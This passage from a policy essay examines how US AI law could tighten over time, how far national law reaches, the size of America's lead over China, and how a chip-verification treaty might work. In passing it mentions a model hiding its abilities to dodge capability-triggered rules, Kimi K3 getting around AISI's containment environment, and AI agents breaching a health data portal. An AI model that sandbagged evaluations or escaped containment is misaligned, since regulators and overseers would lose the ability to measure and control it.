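Legislators could depend less on future votes by writing the stricter rules into law now and having them take effect later. Skladany's *Adaptive AI Laws* recommends triggers that impose a rule once AI reaches a certain point, and sliding scales that tighten rules as models become more capable. For example, a law could eventually forbid companies to connect AI models to robotic laboratories that make new biological agents. Companies would know the rules in advance. Sceptics might also find such a law easier to support, since they expect the strictest rules never to apply.

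Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft AI bill takes a related approach. It would monitor frontier systems mainly through evaluations triggered by a model's capabilities. Manatt's *Major Federal AI Developments Signal a Rapidly Shifting Regulatory Landscape* says the draft is unlikely to advance in its current form.

A capability trigger works only if someone measures the capability correctly. Suppose strict rules apply once a model can complete half of a set of AI research tasks. The developer gives its model two hours per task and reports a score of 45 percent. An outside tester who allowed two days would have found 70 percent. Legislators could partly solve this by applying the rules to every new frontier model until its developer showed that it was below the threshold. Uncertainty about a model's abilities would then delay the developer instead of the regulator. A model that hid its abilities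 well enough could still escape the rules.

Congress can also cancel a trigger when it becomes inconvenient. A 1997 law used a formula to limit what Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans, paid doctors. When the formula began to require large cuts, Congress overrode it 17 times before repealing it in 2015. AI companies would have even more money than doctors to fight a rule that was about to stop their best model.

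Sunset clauses make a law expire unless Congress renews it, which forces legislators to reconsider it. In the June draft, both the main federal duties and the preemption would have lasted three years. Fiefia thought this was too long for the preemption, calling three years "a lifetime in AI". But companies could escape the duties by blocking renewal. The federal ban on assault weapons expired in 2004, after ten years, because Congress didn't renew it.

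FRONTIER's preemption has no expiration date, so companies that got the national standard they wanted would have little reason to return to Congress. A better design would make the duties permanent but let the preemption expire after two or three years. Companies that wanted to renew it would then have to bargain with legislators, who could demand stricter rules in exchange.

Delegated rulemaking, in which Congress sets a goal and lets an agency write the details, can strengthen a law without another vote. The 1962 drug law required "adequate and well-controlled investigations" but left much of the detail open. In 1970, without another disaster to prompt it, the FDA issued regulations that specified what such a study needed, including a proper comparison group. FRONTIER would let the Under Secretary raise the minimum requirements for safety frameworks every year, but not extend the law to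 smaller models.

An agency can also use its discretion to do very little. Bullock notes that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department would write the rules, has generally been sceptical about AI safety. Bullock still thinks the powers would be worth having, because a later crisis might change officials' minds. But FRONTIER provides no money for the new office, whereas the June draft would have authorised $100 million a year for the federal testing center. Courts have also become less willing to let agencies claim broad powers under vague laws, so Congress would have to state clearly that the agency may tighten the rules and by how much.

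## Whether one country's law can be enough

After the break-in at Hugging Face, Australia said an OpenAI agent had also breached a government health data portal, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Australians had no say in how the company tested its models. A superintelligence would make this problem much worse, because its escape in one country could harm people in every other, while a country's law binds only the people, companies and equipment its government can reach.

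Companies outside the United States also need to prevent their models from escaping. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports that in August 2026 Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got around the test environment that Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) was using to contain it.

### How far national law reaches

A government can set conditions for selling to its own public. The EU's AI Act applies to any company that puts a model on the European market, wherever the company is based. But a developer can leave that market and keep training at home. It can also publish its model's weights, as Chinese companies do with most of their best models. Once people have copied the weights, no government can recall them.

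The United States has more power over AI development than the EU because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all American. A federal law could bind the companies most likely to build the first superintelligence.

The United States also has influence over the chips that everyone else needs. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* estimates that it makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, builds the machines that make the most advanced chips, and the American and Dutch governments have blocked sales of those machines to China since 2019. By the end of 2027, American chips will still supply about two-thirds of China's AI computing power. Chinese companies buy some of these chips legally and smuggle others, but mostly they rent them in foreign data centres. In 2025, four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases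 full of hard drives, planning to train a model on rented servers and bring it home.

Governments can close some of these routes. When the United States threatened to restrict chip shipments to Malaysia, Malaysia began requiring export permits, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell about 80 percent. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department tightened its limits on the chips that Chinese companies can rent in overseas data centres, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

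American law can slow a Chinese laboratory down, but it cannot make it test a model or report an escape. American law will also have less influence if China learns to make better chips, and DeepSeek is already moving to Huawei's chips.

### What a delay would cost

Opponents of domestic limits fear that China would overtake the United States during any delay, so the size of the American lead matters. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long open-weight models took to match earlier scores by proprietary ones. On 3 December the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

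Other estimates are longer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap at four months overall in May, but six to seven months for hacking in October. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found a gap of four to seven months in hacking, down from six to ten through most of 2025. 80,000 Hours puts Chinese models about six and a half months behind across dozens of tests. Amodei thinks the American lead is rarely more than six to twelve months.

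The table compares these leads with Amodei's proposed waiting period of 60 to 90 days. The comparison uses the worst case for the United States, in which American progress stops during the wait and Chinese progress does not slow.

| Estimate | Lead in months | Left after 60 days | Left after 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, best open-weight model | 3 | 1 | Almost none |
| Epoch AI, open-weight models overall | 4 | 2 | 1 |
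| Epoch AI, open-weight models at hacking | 6 to 7 | 4 to 5 | 3 to 4 |
| 80,000 Hours, Chinese models | 6.5 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| Amodei, Chinese laboratories | 6 to 12 | 4 to 10 | 3 to 9 |

Even the shortest lead is slightly longer than one wait. The real lead is probably longer than these tests show, because they compare only public models, and the leading American companies have stronger ones they have not released.

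If a wait applies to every new generation, the losses add up. If the lead is six and a half months and each wait shortens it by two, three waits leave two weeks and the fourth puts China ahead. But research would not stop completely. If people and older models kept it going at two-thirds of its normal speed, a 60-day wait would delay research by 20 days, and the lead would last for nearly ten generations. Lifland estimates an even smaller total delay, about two months.

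### Rivals that copy the leader

Chinese progress might also slow if American progress did, because Chinese developers learn from American models. In distillation, a developer asks a stronger model millions of questions and trains its own model to imitate the answers. Anthropic says Alibaba alone exchanged more than 151 million messages with Claude in three months. 80,000 Hours cites estimates that China's shortage of computing power should put it about 13 months behind, and that distillation closes roughly half the gap. Several leading Chinese laboratories deny relying on distillation.

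Suppose a laboratory only copies the leader's products, and finishes each copy six months after the original goes on sale. If the original comes out two months late, so does the copy, and the lead is still six months. If only half of the laboratory's progress came from copying, the same delay would shorten the lead by about one month.

However, Amodei's wait might not have this effect, because a company could still start selling a model on the first day. A Chinese laboratory could copy the model during those 60 to 90 days, or even use it for the research that its maker had to postpone. The wait would protect the American lead better if it also delayed the release, or if companies got better at detecting distillation.

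Copying also helps a laboratory catch up more than it helps it overtake, because a laboratory that has caught up has nobody left to copy. China also has only about a sixteenth of America's computing power. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* reports that limits on chip rental and distillation could widen America's lead, now three to six months, to about nine. The extra time would cover one to three 60-day waits, even if progress stopped during each. Stricter export controls could therefore let America limit its own laboratories with less risk of losing its lead.

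One country's law would not keep dangerous abilities from the public for long. Epoch AI reports that GLM 5.3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, at a cost of about $1,000 per attack. If a law kept an American model with a new ability off the market, the public might have only a few months to prepare before a downloadable model had the same ability.

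### What a treaty would have to verify

A treaty could bind countries that American law cannot, but each country would want proof that the others were complying. Belfield proposes an International AI Agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The new agency would check that national regulators enforced common safety rules, and it would help countries share AI's benefits.

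International AI inspectors would have to confirm that a country had declared all its large data centres. This can be hard: in 1991, nuclear inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme while they were visiting its declared sites. The AI inspectors would also have to judge whether developers' safety tests were sound, which no regulator can yet do reliably in its own country.

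Belfield would support the agency with an agreement on chips, modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Only countries that followed the agency's rules could import the most advanced chips. Each chip would have an identity number and an entry in a register, and auditors would check who had it. The supply chain makes this easier because many steps in making AI chips involve only one to three companies, while each type of nuclear equipment under international control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

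Auditors would also need to know what the chips were doing. They could, for example, send a mathematical puzzle to chips picked at random. A chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run, and the auditor learns nothing else about its work. If a country secretly used 5 percent of its registered chips for such a run, testing 100 registered chips would have a 99.4 percent chance of including at least one of them, but this method would miss any chips that weren't registered.

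How many missing chips a treaty could tolerate depends on how many a dangerous training run needs. An Nvidia H100, an older AI chip, can do roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, so a run of 10^26 operations would take about 32,000 of them three months. 80,000 Hours describes a smuggling network that moved, or tried to move, at least $160 million worth of chips. At $30,000 each, that is about 5,300 chips, which would need a year and a half to do the same run. But if training efficiency triples every year, in two years about 3,600 chips could train an equally capable model in three months. The treaty would then have to become stricter every year to provide the same protection.

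Under the joint halt that Dickens and other advocates of a ban want, inspectors would have to verify that nobody was training a more capable model, but they would not have to judge whether any particular model was safe. They would need to distinguish training from ordinary use, which runs on the same chips. Research on better algorithms would be much harder to detect, because a small team can do it with few chips. Governments would also have to guard existing models, since a thief could carry one away on a few hard drives.

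Belfield expects such institutions to take years or decades to build. The American lead is only months long, so a treaty could not be ready before the lead ran out unless governments moved far faster than they did on nuclear weapons or first agreed on a temporary halt.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The United States sent technical experts, while China sent political and foreign policy officials. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recommends avoiding this mismatch in the new talks. That November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their written summaries of the meeting, according to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions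 on Nukes*.

Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to hold a new dialogue on AI. After their Washington summit in September, both governments confirmed it in writing and promised a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes the dialogue as one on AI's "risks and benefits". The American fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), uses nearly the same words, and neither government's text limits what anyone may build.

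Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that for the channel to work, the United States and China would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree which ones to share. The United States has no federal law requiring such reports, though FRONTIER's 72-hour rule would require them. An international channel therefore depends on domestic law, and also on companies knowing what their models have done. For a week after the attack on Hugging Face, the US government could not have told China whose agents were responsible.

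China might not be candid either. Kendra Schaefer, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, thinks a major security incident could persuade Beijing to restrict open-weight models. But Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It* suggests, based on China's handling of COVID-19, that Beijing would close itself off rather than share what had happened.

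The leaders met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were necessary but gave no details. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) notes that China's official account had one line on the subject, calling for the countries to cooperate against security risks and keep AI "always under human control". The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had also agreed that a human must be involved in any major military action. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement from the talks included that agreement.

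Trump has been clearer about what he opposes. In September 2025 his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that the United States would not accept centralised international control of AI. A year later Trump told the United Nations that he would not stifle the industry's growth, and in Shenzhen he rejected "any form of globalist regulation". Creating an agency like Belfield's would require Trump to change his mind or leave office.

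### Two readings of the race

Sacks has said "every month counts" because China is only six to nine months behind. On this view, a domestic limit gives part of the lead to an authoritarian government without making anyone safer. Bessent adds that the lead is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* quotes Trump refusing to put on "brakes", but he also claimed a lead of at least a year. If he is right about the lead, the United States can wait several times and still be ahead.

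80,000 Hours points out that Sacks also pushed to loosen restrictions on Nvidia's sales abroad while advising Trump. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that such sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. That policy is coherent, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that the country cannot spare two months.

The same race can be a reason for an agreement, since each country would be safer if both slowed down. They are more likely to keep the agreement if they think the technology is very dangerous. Suppose a country values a safe, shared outcome at 50, winning alone at 100 and a catastrophe at minus 1,000. If its government puts the chance that racing ends in catastrophe at 1 percent, racing against a rival that has slowed down is worth 89, which is more than 50, so it will be tempted to cheat. At 10 percent, racing is worth minus 10, and the government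 will prefer to keep the agreement. The two options are equal at about 4.5 percent. Verification still matters a great deal, because even a frightened government may race if it thinks its rival is racing. Holding back would then mean giving up the prize, and it might remove little of the danger.

Beijing's view of the danger is unclear. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports that state media called the September appeals for a slowdown a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance. Chinese policymakers generally treat AI as a risk they can manage. Yet China's official safety frameworks have included loss of control since 2024, and officials are planning a law covering AI's full life cycle. Zhipu co-founder Tang Jie says recursive self-improvement will require international cooperation. Chinese companies have also begun to commission outside safety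 tests, but only 3.6 percent of 857 model releases up to mid-September came with a safety report, according to an analysis Thorbecke cites.

Some cooperation is possible without a slowdown. The University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026) argues that the United States does not need to trust China or share its best models to have an interest in AI safety. The two countries could exchange warnings about escaped agents without such trust or sharing, but a limit on training would require far more cooperation.

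Amodei wants to negotiate with China while keeping the export controls. The controls help preserve the lead that allows a delay. They also give Washington something to trade, because Belfield's chip agreement would offer advanced chips to countries that accept inspection. China might see the offer as another attempt to hold it back. If China accepted the chips and later broke the agreement, it would be better equipped to race than it is now.
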